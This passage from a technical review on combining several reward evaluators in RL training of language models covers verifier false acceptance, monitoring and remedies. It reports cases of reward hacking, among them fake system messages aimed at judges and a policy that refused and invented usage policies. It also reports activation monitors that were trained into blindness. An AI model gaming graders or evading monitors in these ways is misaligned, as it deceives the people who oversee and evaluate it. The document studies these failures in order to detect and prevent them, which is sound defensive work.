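After these failures, Huang and colleagues built a probe from 471 problems and 13 types of bad answer, including empty symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and bare assertions that the answer is correct. For each problem and type, they gave each verifier one bad answer alongside the reference answer. The table gives the share of bad answers that each verifier accepted, for five of the 16 model-based verifiers tested.

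| Verifier | Empty symbols | Average, 13 types | Worst type | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 22.8% | 61.6% | Not tried |
| Fine-tuned 1.5B | 29.5% | 18.8% | 35.0% | Yes |
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B | 23.6% | 12.3% | 25.5% | No |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 1.2% | 10.0% | Not tried |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.1% | No |

The most robust verifiers were the two xVerify models, which are *discriminative*, meaning that they return a verdict without writing out reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that a bad answer has more chances to mislead a verifier that writes out its reasoning. They also trained a policy with xVerify-3B-Ia as the second check. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's at all seven checkpoints they list, the last at step 550. This is good evidence, but it comes from one run, and the last checkpoint is only about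 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned verifier failed.

The policy did not exploit the off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, even though that verifier accepted 23.6% of empty symbols and about twice as much gibberish as the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were not strong enough to find the weakness, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same policy model found the same kind of weakness in the fine-tuned verifier. Chance may also have played a part. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a different judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly onto empty responses. If a verifier has failed the probe, one training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

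### False acceptance under "any" and "all"

Suppose evaluator $k$ accepts a fraction $f_k$ of some type of bad response, and the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Under an "any" rule, a bad response fails only if every evaluator rejects it. Under an "all" rule, it passes only if every evaluator accepts it. The false-acceptance rates of the two rules are therefore

$$F_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_k (1 - f_k), \qquad F_{\text{all}} = \prod_k f_k$$

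Qwen2.5-72B falsely accepts 0.4% of empty-symbol answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B falsely accepts 29.7%. If their errors were independent, requiring any one verifier to accept would let through about 30% of these answers ($1 - 0.996 \times 0.703$), while requiring all to accept would let through about 0.12% ($0.004 \times 0.297$). The "any" rule's false-acceptance rate would be about 75 times that of the stronger verifier alone. In a hybrid verifier, the rules accept almost no junk, so nearly all false acceptances come from the language model.

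The same formulas apply to correct answers, many of which an "all" rule can reject. Two independent verifiers that each accept 86% of correct answers would together accept 98% under "any" but only 74% under "all".

Real evaluators often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated that a panel of nine language-model judges carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

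Shared errors make the true rate lower than the formula predicts under "any" and higher under "all". In the example with empty symbols, this barely matters for "any", because the rate must lie between 29.7% and 30.1%. Under "all", it could be as high as 0.4%, more than three times the formula's figure. Running the whole combination on a set of bad responses and counting the acceptances is safer than multiplying separate rates.

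### Why exploits pay most on hard prompts

A verifier's precision depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a hybrid accepts 97% of correct responses and 10% of incorrect ones. If the policy solves 90% of attempts, about 99% of the accepted responses are correct. On a prompt that it solves 2% of the time, only about 17% are. Precision measured on a strong model's responses is therefore a poor guide to precision on prompts that a weaker policy finds hard.

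GRPO strengthens the effect. Suppose one of the eight responses in a group uses a trick that the evaluators accept 30% of the time, and the other seven are honest attempts.

- On a hard prompt, all seven honest attempts fail. If the trick works, its advantage is 2.65. If it doesn't, all eight rewards are zero and so are the advantages. The average is about +0.79.
- On an easy prompt, all seven honest attempts pass. If the trick works, all eight rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. If it doesn't, its advantage is −2.65. The average is about −1.85.

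Training therefore discourages the trick on easy prompts and encourages it on hard ones, where the model loses nothing if an attempt fails. A second evaluator often helps most on these same hard prompts, because the rules wrongly reject more answers there.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found groups like this when training small models to write code. The reward came from the three or so tests supplied with each task in a public dataset, and Zhang rechecked the programs with about a hundred extra tests per task. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed them. An audit of all 2,821 such programs from one model found that about half contained real bugs, while others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.

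### What measurements before training can predict

Youden's index $J$, a common summary of a verifier's accuracy, is the share of correct responses it accepts minus the share of bad ones it accepts. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors shrink the training signal by a factor of $J$, so they mostly slow learning as long as $J$ is positive. Suppose that adding a second evaluator under the "any" rule raises the acceptance of correct responses from 86% to 96%, and that of bad responses from 0% to 5%. $J$ rises from 0.86 to 0.91, which is an improvement if the extra errors are random, but perhaps not if the second evaluator accepts those bad responses because they contain a phrase that the policy can learn to repeat.

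In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how false acceptances affect training by deliberately adding them to a perfect verifier for long sums. With the perfect verifier, one model reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the verifier also accepted every response containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When it instead accepted every response containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

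The damage depended mainly on how often the untrained policy already produced the rewarded text, and on whether responses containing that text were usually better or worse than the rest. A lower error rate could do more harm. For example, accepting answers within a certain distance of the truth made accuracy level off, but accepting only those on one side of the truth led to worse results, even though this is a smaller set.

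Zhang's audit predicted where wrong programs would earn reward better than it predicted how much damage they would do. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the starting model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks where the audit had found a problem, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

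After 400 steps, however, the policy trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points behind one trained on the extra tests. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones. The accepted programs looked like honest attempts, and their bugs varied from task to task. A lone brace is more dangerous because the policy can use it on any prompt.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (October 2026) asked whether measurements made before training predict exploitation. Wang used GRPO to train two small policies on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 pairings. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the reference answer. For each pairing, Wang set the acceptance threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct responses.

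At the start, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong responses. By steps 101 to 150, they accepted between 47% and 99%, and the rate had risen by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 in every pairing. No policy's average accuracy on unseen problems rose by more than four points at any stage. The wrong responses that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

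The best-supported predictor was the judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct response above a random wrong one. Judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). But judges that started out similar could still end with different false acceptance rates. A Llama judge and an OLMo judge had AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83 and initially accepted 28% and 27% of the smaller policy's wrong responses. By the end, they accepted 76% and 89%.

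Wang also screened eight other measurements on eight of the pairings to find a better predictor. The best was a measure of how steeply the chance of a correct response rises with the judge's score. Wang fixed this measure's predictions before training the smaller policy against three new judges. AUC ranked the three correctly, while the new measure got two of the three pairwise comparisons right. The test was inconclusive because a random guess would rank three judges correctly one time in six.

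These results come from policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, with two to four runs per pairing. They also apply only to judges with no special training as verifiers, which matters because fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' verifier both more accurate and easier to fool.

### Which bad responses to collect

An audit can rule out some evaluators, but it cannot show that the rest are safe. It should start with responses that have no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested evaluators with blank spaces, single punctuation marks and openers such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them. They chose these after one of their training runs collapsed into producing such openers. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone up to 35% of the time, and a model trained as a verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of problems in one mathematics dataset.

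The audit should use the same judging prompt, answer-extraction code and kind of problems as the planned run. Qwen2.5-72B accepted a lone colon 49% of the time on one of Zhao and colleagues' datasets, but it accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols in Huang and colleagues' probe, which used different prompts and problems. Zhao and colleagues also found that judges were much harder to fool when the judging prompt left out the question.

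Besides empty responses, the set should include:

- **Text aimed at the evaluator.** Examples are fake system messages, instructions to accept, and claims that someone has already checked the answer.
- **Unfinished responses.** One of Wang's judges accepted 97% of the wrong responses that ran into the length limit.
- **The starting policy's own wrong answers.** Sixteen attempts per prompt, as in Zhang's audit, will also show which prompts the policy rarely solves.
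- **Wrong answers from stronger models.** These stand in for what the policy may write later. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

The test set should also include correct answers in unusual formats, to measure how many good responses the second evaluator recovers and so whether an "any" rule is worth its risk.

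### How many to collect

A small sample can easily miss a serious weakness. Zhang points out that if an evaluator accepts none of 4 bad responses, its true false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 60%. If it accepts none of a larger sample of $n$ bad responses, the upper end of the 95% interval is about $3.7/n$, or 0.8% for 471 responses. About 120 bad responses with none accepted are enough to show that the rate is below 3%.

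These numbers apply to each type of bad response separately, because an average can hide the worst type. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of bad answers overall but 10% of fake system messages. Each response should also come from a different problem, since an evaluator's verdicts on the same problem tend to agree. If a type includes several phrases, each phrase needs its own count, because the policy can learn to use whichever one is accepted most often.

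### What rate should bar an evaluator

The published experiments do not support a universal limit on false acceptance, but the policy's success rate on hard prompts suggests how to set one. The policy gains from using a trick on a prompt if the evaluators accept the trick more often than they accept its honest attempts. If the policy solves the hardest training prompts once in 16 attempts, or about 6% of the time, a 3% limit on how often evaluators accept the worst type of bad response leaves a reasonable margin. Wang's results suggest the margin should be at least this large, because false-acceptance rates there roughly doubled or tripled during training.

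The limit applies to the combined false-acceptance rate under the "any" rule. If four evaluators have independent weaknesses to the same type of response, each must falsely accept less than about 0.75% of those responses to keep the total under 3%. On prompts that the policy never solves honestly, any false acceptance rewards exploiting the evaluators more than answering honestly, so the limit would have to be zero. Developers can remove those prompts or score them with the rules alone.

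Of the 16 verifiers that Huang and colleagues probed, only the two xVerify models kept false acceptances below 3% on every type of input. A 3% limit would therefore exclude the off-the-shelf verifier that raised accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3%. Excluding it may do little harm, because the xVerify hybrid scored 21.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, compared with 20.4% for the off-the-shelf hybrid.

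Developers can sometimes repair an evaluator that fails these tests. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them as wrong. Adding them to a verifier's training data brought false acceptance of blank spaces, punctuation and opening phrases close to zero on most of their tests, without making the verifier worse at ordinary grading. A retest needs new bad responses, because a repaired evaluator may reject only the kinds it was trained on. Gupta and Joshi describe judges that researchers had trained to resist a set of misleading tokens. When the researchers searched for new tokens, the judges accepted bad responses containing them 9% to 31% of the time.

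## Detecting the problem during training

An evaluator can pass every test before training and still fail later, because the policy starts writing responses that weren't in the test set. Monitoring therefore has to check whether one evaluator is gaining influence and whether the responses it favours are really better. Influence is easy to track from logged scores and weights, but checking whether the responses are better requires an evaluator that takes no part in training.

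### Log every evaluator's scores

At each training step, the code should pick a few percent of the responses at random, before any evaluator scores them, and score them with every evaluator, including those with little or no weight. If the log covers only the evaluators the rule selected, readers can't tell how the others would have rated the same text. For each sampled response, the log should contain the prompt, the response, each raw and normalised score, the weights, the combined reward and the advantage.

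Under the maximum or the exponential rule, every evaluator already scores every response, so logging the scores requires only storage. With a router, logging also requires running the unselected evaluators. If a step produces 512 responses and the router selects among four evaluators, scoring 5% of the responses with the other three adds about 78 scores to the router's 512, or 15%. The extra evaluators can score saved text later, so they don't need to be in memory during training.

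An evaluator can have a large weight and still have little effect on the update, because under GRPO a group of responses with equal rewards has no effect. *CONCUR* (2026), a method for training on several tasks at once, measures each task's influence as its share of the batch's total squared advantage. Mathematics supplied 27% of the total in one run with an existing method and 18% with a version of CONCUR. Dividing the same total by which evaluator had the most weight on each response roughly measures each evaluator's influence.

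Recording which kinds of responses earn reward also helps. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) describes a training phase that added a reward for using the target language to the reward for a correct answer. Incorrect responses received between 44% and 82% of the total reward. Some reward for incomplete work is normal early in training, so a rising share is more worrying than a high one.

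For a model trained on coding tasks, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes searching groups of responses for suspicious passes and for different grades on nearly identical code. In a run with several evaluators, different grades on nearly identical text suggest either noise or a change in the evaluator with the most weight.

### Track weight shares on fixed prompts

An evaluator's share of the weight can change because the mix of prompts changes. Suppose an evaluator gets 70% of the weight on mathematics prompts and 20% on everything else. If mathematics grows from 50% to 80% of the batch, the evaluator's share rises from 45% to 60%, even if the policy stays the same. To rule out this cause, developers can choose about 1,000 prompts before training, have every checkpoint respond to them, and apply the run's weighting rule to the responses. Each check requires generating about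 as much text as two training steps of 512 responses each, and scoring the responses with every evaluator.

With an unchanging formula such as the maximum, a shift in share on these prompts must come from the responses, apart from noise in the scores. With a router, it may also come from what the router has learned. Running the current router on saved inputs from the starting policy separates the two causes. If the share has moved on the saved inputs as well, the router itself has changed. (A collapsed router gives nearly the same shares for every type of prompt.)

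An evaluator's share of the weight can rise because the policy has improved, so a rise alone is not evidence of harm. For example, when a policy learns to write valid proofs, a proof checker may start to give the highest scores on prompts where a style judge used to. The share can also stay constant while the policy exploits an evaluator that already had most of the weight. Shifts on different kinds of responses can cancel out in the total, so developers should break the shares down by prompt type and by simple features such as length or the use of lists.

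### Compare the favoured score with the others

The next signal is the gap between the score that counts most and the mean of the others. If evaluator $k^*$ has the most weight on a response, the gap is

$$g = r_{k^*} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k^*} r_j$$

A growing gap means the other evaluators increasingly disagree with the one that sets the reward. The calculation uses scores already in the log, so it adds almost no compute.

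Under the maximum, selection inflation makes the gap positive from the first batch. For $K$ equally accurate evaluators with independent errors, the gap starts at about $\sigma m_K K/(K-1)$, which is $1.13\sigma$ for two evaluators and $1.37\sigma$ for four. Subtracting the starting policy's gap from each later one corrects for this. Wahi uses the same subtraction for a similar problem in comparing training reward with true quality.

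The gap can also grow for good reasons. If only one of four evaluators runs the code, its scores will diverge from the others' as the programs improve. And the gap can shrink while hacking gets worse, if the policy learns to fool the remaining evaluators too.

### Rescore checkpoints with equal weights

Averaging the logged scores with equal weights shows whether the policy would still seem to improve if its responses could not affect the weights. In the earlier example, moving from the honest response to the flattering one raises the policy's reward under the maximum but lowers its equal-weight average from 0.70 to 0.55.

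The equal-weight score, a plain average across evaluators, can be calculated from existing scores. If those scores need standardising, developers should use the starting policy's averages and standard deviations throughout, because restandardising at each checkpoint would reset every average to zero and hide any progress. A fall in the equal-weight score may reflect an acceptable trade, for example when one evaluator overrates length and the policy has become more concise. A rise is weak evidence of improvement, because averaging does not reduce errors that the evaluators share.

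### Grade checkpoints with a held-out evaluator

A held-out evaluator gives the most direct evidence about quality. Huang and colleagues needed only one, GPT-4o, to expose the failure of their fine-tuned verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with rubric grades from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They evaluated it with a panel of three judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), whose grades never entered the reward.

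The policy answered the same 300 test prompts every 25 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues took the rubric criteria that the training judge accepted at that checkpoint but not at the previous one, and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three panel judges rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. Under the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, also supported the panel's verdict. With the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the training reward was still rising.

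The share of newly accepted criteria that were accepted wrongly can also rise without new exploitation. A judge that makes random mistakes will newly accept some unmet criteria at every checkpoint. Once the policy stops making real improvements, those mistakes make up a larger share of the newly accepted criteria. A fall in the panel's own scores is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a rise in this share.

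The panel has to grade 900 responses per checkpoint, or about 16,000 over 450 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a cheaper signal that requires no outside judge. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view. The code then compares how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y\,|\,\text{prompt}) - \log \pi(y\,|\,\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

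where both log-probabilities are averages per token. A value close to zero means that the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric in front of it. In all four main runs, $\Delta$ had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's reward, and it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. It can therefore help to choose a stopping point, but it doesn't identify which evaluator is at fault.

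Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the training judge went wrong in 53,447 cases. In 36% of them, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response never stated, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related point. These proportions barely changed during training, so a sample of errors from the first checkpoints is a good guide to which kinds will multiply later.

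### When the held-out evaluator is wrong too

A held-out evaluator that uses the same rubric as the training judge will miss whatever the rubric omits. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. At least one held-out grade should therefore come from a judge that is not given the rubric.

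Training can also produce responses that fool evaluators it never used. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the larger one for measurement. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, the policies trained against them showed the usual pattern, with the training reward rising and the larger judge's scores eventually falling. When the small judges reasoned first, the policies scored very highly with the larger judge as well.

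The policy got those high scores by learning to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then praise its own refusal. An 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark this way, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The held-out evaluators were not very independent, because the small judges had learned from the larger judge's written reasoning and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the larger judge. A person reading twenty of the highest-scoring responses would probably have spotted the trick.

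The best check on a held-out judge is a set of human labels that nobody used to tune it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune its prompt, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

### Specialisation or exploitation

An evaluator's overall share of the weight can be the same under useful specialisation and exploitation. The two differ in how that share varies across prompts and over time, and in whether held-out evaluators' scores also improve.

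| Weight share on the fixed prompts | Held-out scores rise | Held-out scores stay flat or fall |
|---|---|---|
| Differs by prompt type, steady over time | Useful specialisation | Stalled learning, or exploitation of an evaluator that already dominated |
| Moves on the same prompts as the policy changes | Real improvement that one evaluator measures best | Probable exploitation |

### Test on training prompts as well as new ones

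Held-out evaluation normally uses prompts that the policy has not trained on, but some kinds of exploitation barely show up on those prompts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, compared training prompts with held-out ones in 814 training runs. They used GRPO to teach policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run trained on 750 questions and tested on about 750 others.

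A judge accepted wrong answers from the policy it had trained more often than other judges did. The gap was 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. The policies had mostly memorised which wrong answer earned a reward on each question. In a cleaner test, an artificial evaluator accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern for the policy to learn. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers on training questions and about 35% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

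Memorisation depended more on repetition than on the length of training. Training on each question a second time raised the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 12 percentage points, and by the fifth time the share had risen by 24 to 28 points. Training for 100 more steps without more repetition added at most 3 points. The risk is therefore lower for developers who train on each prompt only once.

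Errors that follow a visible pattern did spread to new questions. When the evaluator rewarded long wrong answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs, and the effect was about two thirds as large as on training questions. This matters for favourable weighting because, if an evaluator overrates lists or length, a policy can learn to get high scores from it on any prompt.

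When a judge wrongly rejects answers across a whole category of questions, the policy can also learn to refuse that category. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The Llama policy trained with it then refused 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the policy answered 94% of the refused questions correctly, so training had not erased the information. In another experiment, changing only the verdicts on those 12 training answers, from all accepted to all rejected, raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

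Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the lost category. Adding judges did not prevent the loss, because they shared the doubt. Training on the majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of these capitals for one policy and 95% for the other. A reward for matching the untrained policy's own most common answer removed only about a tenth of the capitals and came within 0.2 points of the answer key's results on a 100-point scale. That method required an agreement threshold, which developers have to check on labelled questions.

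The fixed prompt set should therefore include both training prompts and new ones, with results reported separately for each. If held-out evaluators find a problem only on the training prompts, the policy has probably memorised individual errors. If they find it on both, the policy has learned a habit that users will encounter. Yue and Vance studied only short answers, so the balance between memorised errors and habits that spread to new prompts may differ for essays or code.

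### Signals from inside the models

Another approach looks for unusual responses in a reward model's internal representations. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model called InfoRM for this purpose. Its training compresses each response into a vector that keeps what is useful for predicting human preferences and discards as much else as possible. The detection procedure runs like this:

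1. InfoRM computes vectors for responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. The code records their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. For each response from the current policy, with vector $s$, the code computes the squared Mahalanobis distance $(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$. This measures how far the response lies from the earlier ones, allowing for directions in which they already varied widely.
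3. If the earlier vectors are roughly normal, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution. The code flags a response if the probability of a distance at least that large is below 1%.
4. The share of flagged responses is the warning signal. It should be about 1% for a policy that has not changed.

Across four models and three main datasets, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply under an ordinary reward model. The outliers matched responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking. A developer can use InfoRM only to monitor training this way, while training the policy against other evaluators. This requires training one extra reward model and running it once on each response.

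Miao and colleagues found that the test works only with InfoRM's vectors. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking, so developers can't apply the test to whatever reward models they already have. The test also measures distance from the starting policy, not quality, so it could flag a useful new skill. It could also miss an exploit that depends on details InfoRM discards.

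Other detectors read the policy's own activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains a classifier on activations from a normal model and from one fine-tuned on examples of hacking. The classifier needs these examples in advance, so it may miss a new exploit.

Monitors that detect hacking should not be part of the training loss. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), some runs penalised the policy directly whenever a monitor of its activations detected hacking. By step 720, those monitors flagged none of a fixed set of 278 hacking responses, in any of three repeats with four kinds of monitor. Training had changed the activations so that the monitors no longer worked. Two kinds of monitor still caught nearly all of the same responses when they had affected only the reward, but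 using a monitor solely for measurement avoids the risk.

### How large a change has to be

Small changes between checkpoints are often due to chance. With 1,000 prompts and one response to each, a rate near 50% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/1000}$, or 1.58 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 2.24 points. At the 95% confidence level, a difference has to exceed 1.96 times that, about 4.4 points, to be distinguishable from sampling error. With 300 prompts, it has to exceed 8 points.

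Those figures treat the two sets of responses as independent. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints gives a more precise comparison, because some prompts are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error in this case as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{corr}(s_A, s_B)}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two checkpoints' scores on each prompt. If their correlation is 0.5, the limit for 1,000 prompts falls from 4.4 points to 3.1.

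Extra responses to the same prompt reduce variance less than extra prompts do. In one of Miller's examples, four responses per prompt halve the variance, whereas four times as many prompts would cut it to a quarter. Related prompts, such as several questions about one passage, also provide less information than the same number of unrelated prompts. Accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

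Frequent monitoring also produces false alarms. Five signals at 20 checkpoints make 100 comparisons, and if nothing has changed, about five will exceed the 95% limit by chance. Dividing the 5% error rate by 100 to correct for this raises the limit from 4.4 points to about 7.8. Developers can also measure the noise by sampling two sets of responses from the same checkpoint and comparing them as if they came from different ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this null test, and cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

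### An invented run

The following numbers are invented. A style judge, a correctness judge and a completeness judge score each response, and the highest score is the reward. The fixed set has 1,000 prompts, half of them mathematical.

| Step | Combined reward | Style judge's weight share | Gap to the other scores | Equal-weight score | Accepted by held-out evaluator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
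| 0 | 0.62 | 34% | 0.12 | 0.54 | 48% | Baseline |
| 100 | 0.70 | 36% | 0.12 | 0.62 | 55% | Real improvement |
| 200 | 0.78 | 49% | 0.21 | 0.64 | 54% | Warning |
| 300 | 0.88 | 78% | 0.39 | 0.62 | 46% | Probable exploitation |

At step 100, the held-out acceptance rate has risen by 7 points, more than the 4.4 points that chance would explain, and the weight share has hardly changed. By step 200, the style judge has gained 13 points of weight on the same prompts, but the held-out rate has not improved. By step 300, the held-out rate has fallen 9 points from its peak, more than even the stricter limit of 7.8, while the combined reward is at its highest.

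Breaking the share down by prompt type makes the problem easier to diagnose. At the start, the style judge set the reward for 12% of mathematics prompts and 56% of the others, which is reasonable specialisation. At step 300, it set the reward for 72% of mathematics prompts, although it cannot check a proof. If the held-out rate had instead risen to 65%, the same shift might have meant that the policy had learned to explain its solutions better. A developer watching this run should pause at step 200, keep the checkpoint from step 100, and test whether the style judge is the cause.

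### Retrain briefly without the suspect

The most direct test is to restart from the last good checkpoint and train several short branches on the same prompts. One branch keeps the original rule, another removes the suspected evaluator, and a third keeps all the evaluators but fixes each prompt's weights at their average over the starting policy's responses.

Removing the style judge should stop the decline in held-out quality if the policy was exploiting that judge. If the judge was contributing useful information, removing it should lower held-out quality on the prompts where it had the most weight. The frozen branch holds the evaluator weights constant to isolate the effect of the weighting rule. If held-out scores improve in this branch, the policy's influence over the weights was part of the problem. If they fall as far as they did when the weights could change, the evaluator's errors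 are harmful even at a constant weight.

It is better to start a branch from a checkpoint before the problem became widespread, because removing an evaluator does not penalise a habit that the policy has already learned. But a branch that starts too early may end before the exploit appears. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found exploits taking hold anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In five of six runs, the share of responses using the exploit rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after it took hold. Branches of about 100 steps from the first warning are therefore a reasonable compromise.

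Identical runs can diverge by chance, so each branch needs repeating. Running three branches three times each for 100 steps takes 900 steps, which may be more than the original run. Developers can start by running each branch once and add repeats only if the difference between branches is small.

### Plant a known bias

Developers can also add an evaluator with a deliberate, harmless bias and see whether the policy learns to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues did this with a fixed weight. One judge graded each response against a rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward whenever the response had a particular feature. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each of four features (certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format) on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions.

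A run counted as hacking from the first step at which the reward had clearly diverged from the rubric grade and the feature favored by the planted bias had become common among high-scoring responses. Requiring both avoids blaming the bias for a gap that has another cause. Six of the eight runs showed hacking. On HealthBench, the policy that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias.

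The policy started exploiting a bias sooner the more the favored feature already tended to appear in good responses. Blessing phrases in health answers were about equally common in good and bad responses, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise in the instruction-following task was more common in bad responses, and the policy started exploiting it only at step 478.

Wang, Hao and colleagues could also test automatic detectors, because the planted bias gave each run a known starting point for hacking. A language-model agent that compared early and late responses in the training logs found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting point were off by an average of 20 steps. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.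 The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it did not measure false alarms.

This test could be extended to weights that depend on the response, though this is only a proposal. The developer would copy one of the run's evaluators, make the copy reward a harmless word with a bonus, and add it to the pool under the real weighting rule. One control run would use the same copy without the bonus, and another would keep the bonus but freeze the weights. Under favourable weighting, the copy's share of the weight and the frequency of the word should rise together. If the word spreads faster than it does with frozen weights, the difference measures how much the weighting rule adds to the evaluator's own bias.

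The planted feature has to be rewarded often enough for the policy to find it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a policy exploited a deliberately flawed judge after roughly 300 rewarded responses. If a word appears in 1% of responses, the bonus always applies and each step produces 256 responses, the policy will reach 300 rewarded responses in about 120 steps. If a test ends well before then and the word's frequency hasn't changed, that is weak evidence that the weighting rule is safe.

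## Choosing a safer way to combine evaluators

A developer who finds that a weighting rule is favourable can choose from several replacements, each suited to a different kind of evaluator error. Some stop the response from affecting the weights at all. Others limit that effect, or reverse it so that low scores count more than high ones. No combining rule can correct a mistake that all the evaluators make.

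### Fixed and prompt-only weights

Fixed weights are the simplest replacement. Fooling an evaluator then raises the combined reward only in proportion to that evaluator's weight, but the policy may still improve on an easier reward and neglect a harder one, as it did in the experiments with correctness and brevity. Fixed weights also can't account for an evaluator being more reliable on some kinds of prompts than on others.

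Weights that depend only on the prompt can take advantage of evaluators being good at different things. Suppose evaluator A's errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ on mathematics and $2\sigma$ on stories, evaluator B's are the reverse, and all the errors are independent. Equal weights give the combined reward an error of $1.12\sigma$ on both kinds of prompt, which is worse than using only the better evaluator for each. The best weights here are proportional to one over the variance of each evaluator's errors. They give the better evaluator a weight of 0.8 on each kind of prompt and reduce the error to $0.89\sigma$. No single set of fixed weights does as well on both.

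Setting weights this way requires labelled responses for each kind of prompt. Those responses come from the current policy, and an evaluator that judges them accurately may be easy to fool later. The policy gains more from fooling an evaluator with a weight of 0.8 than one with a weight of 0.5, so it is sensible to limit prompt-only weights too.

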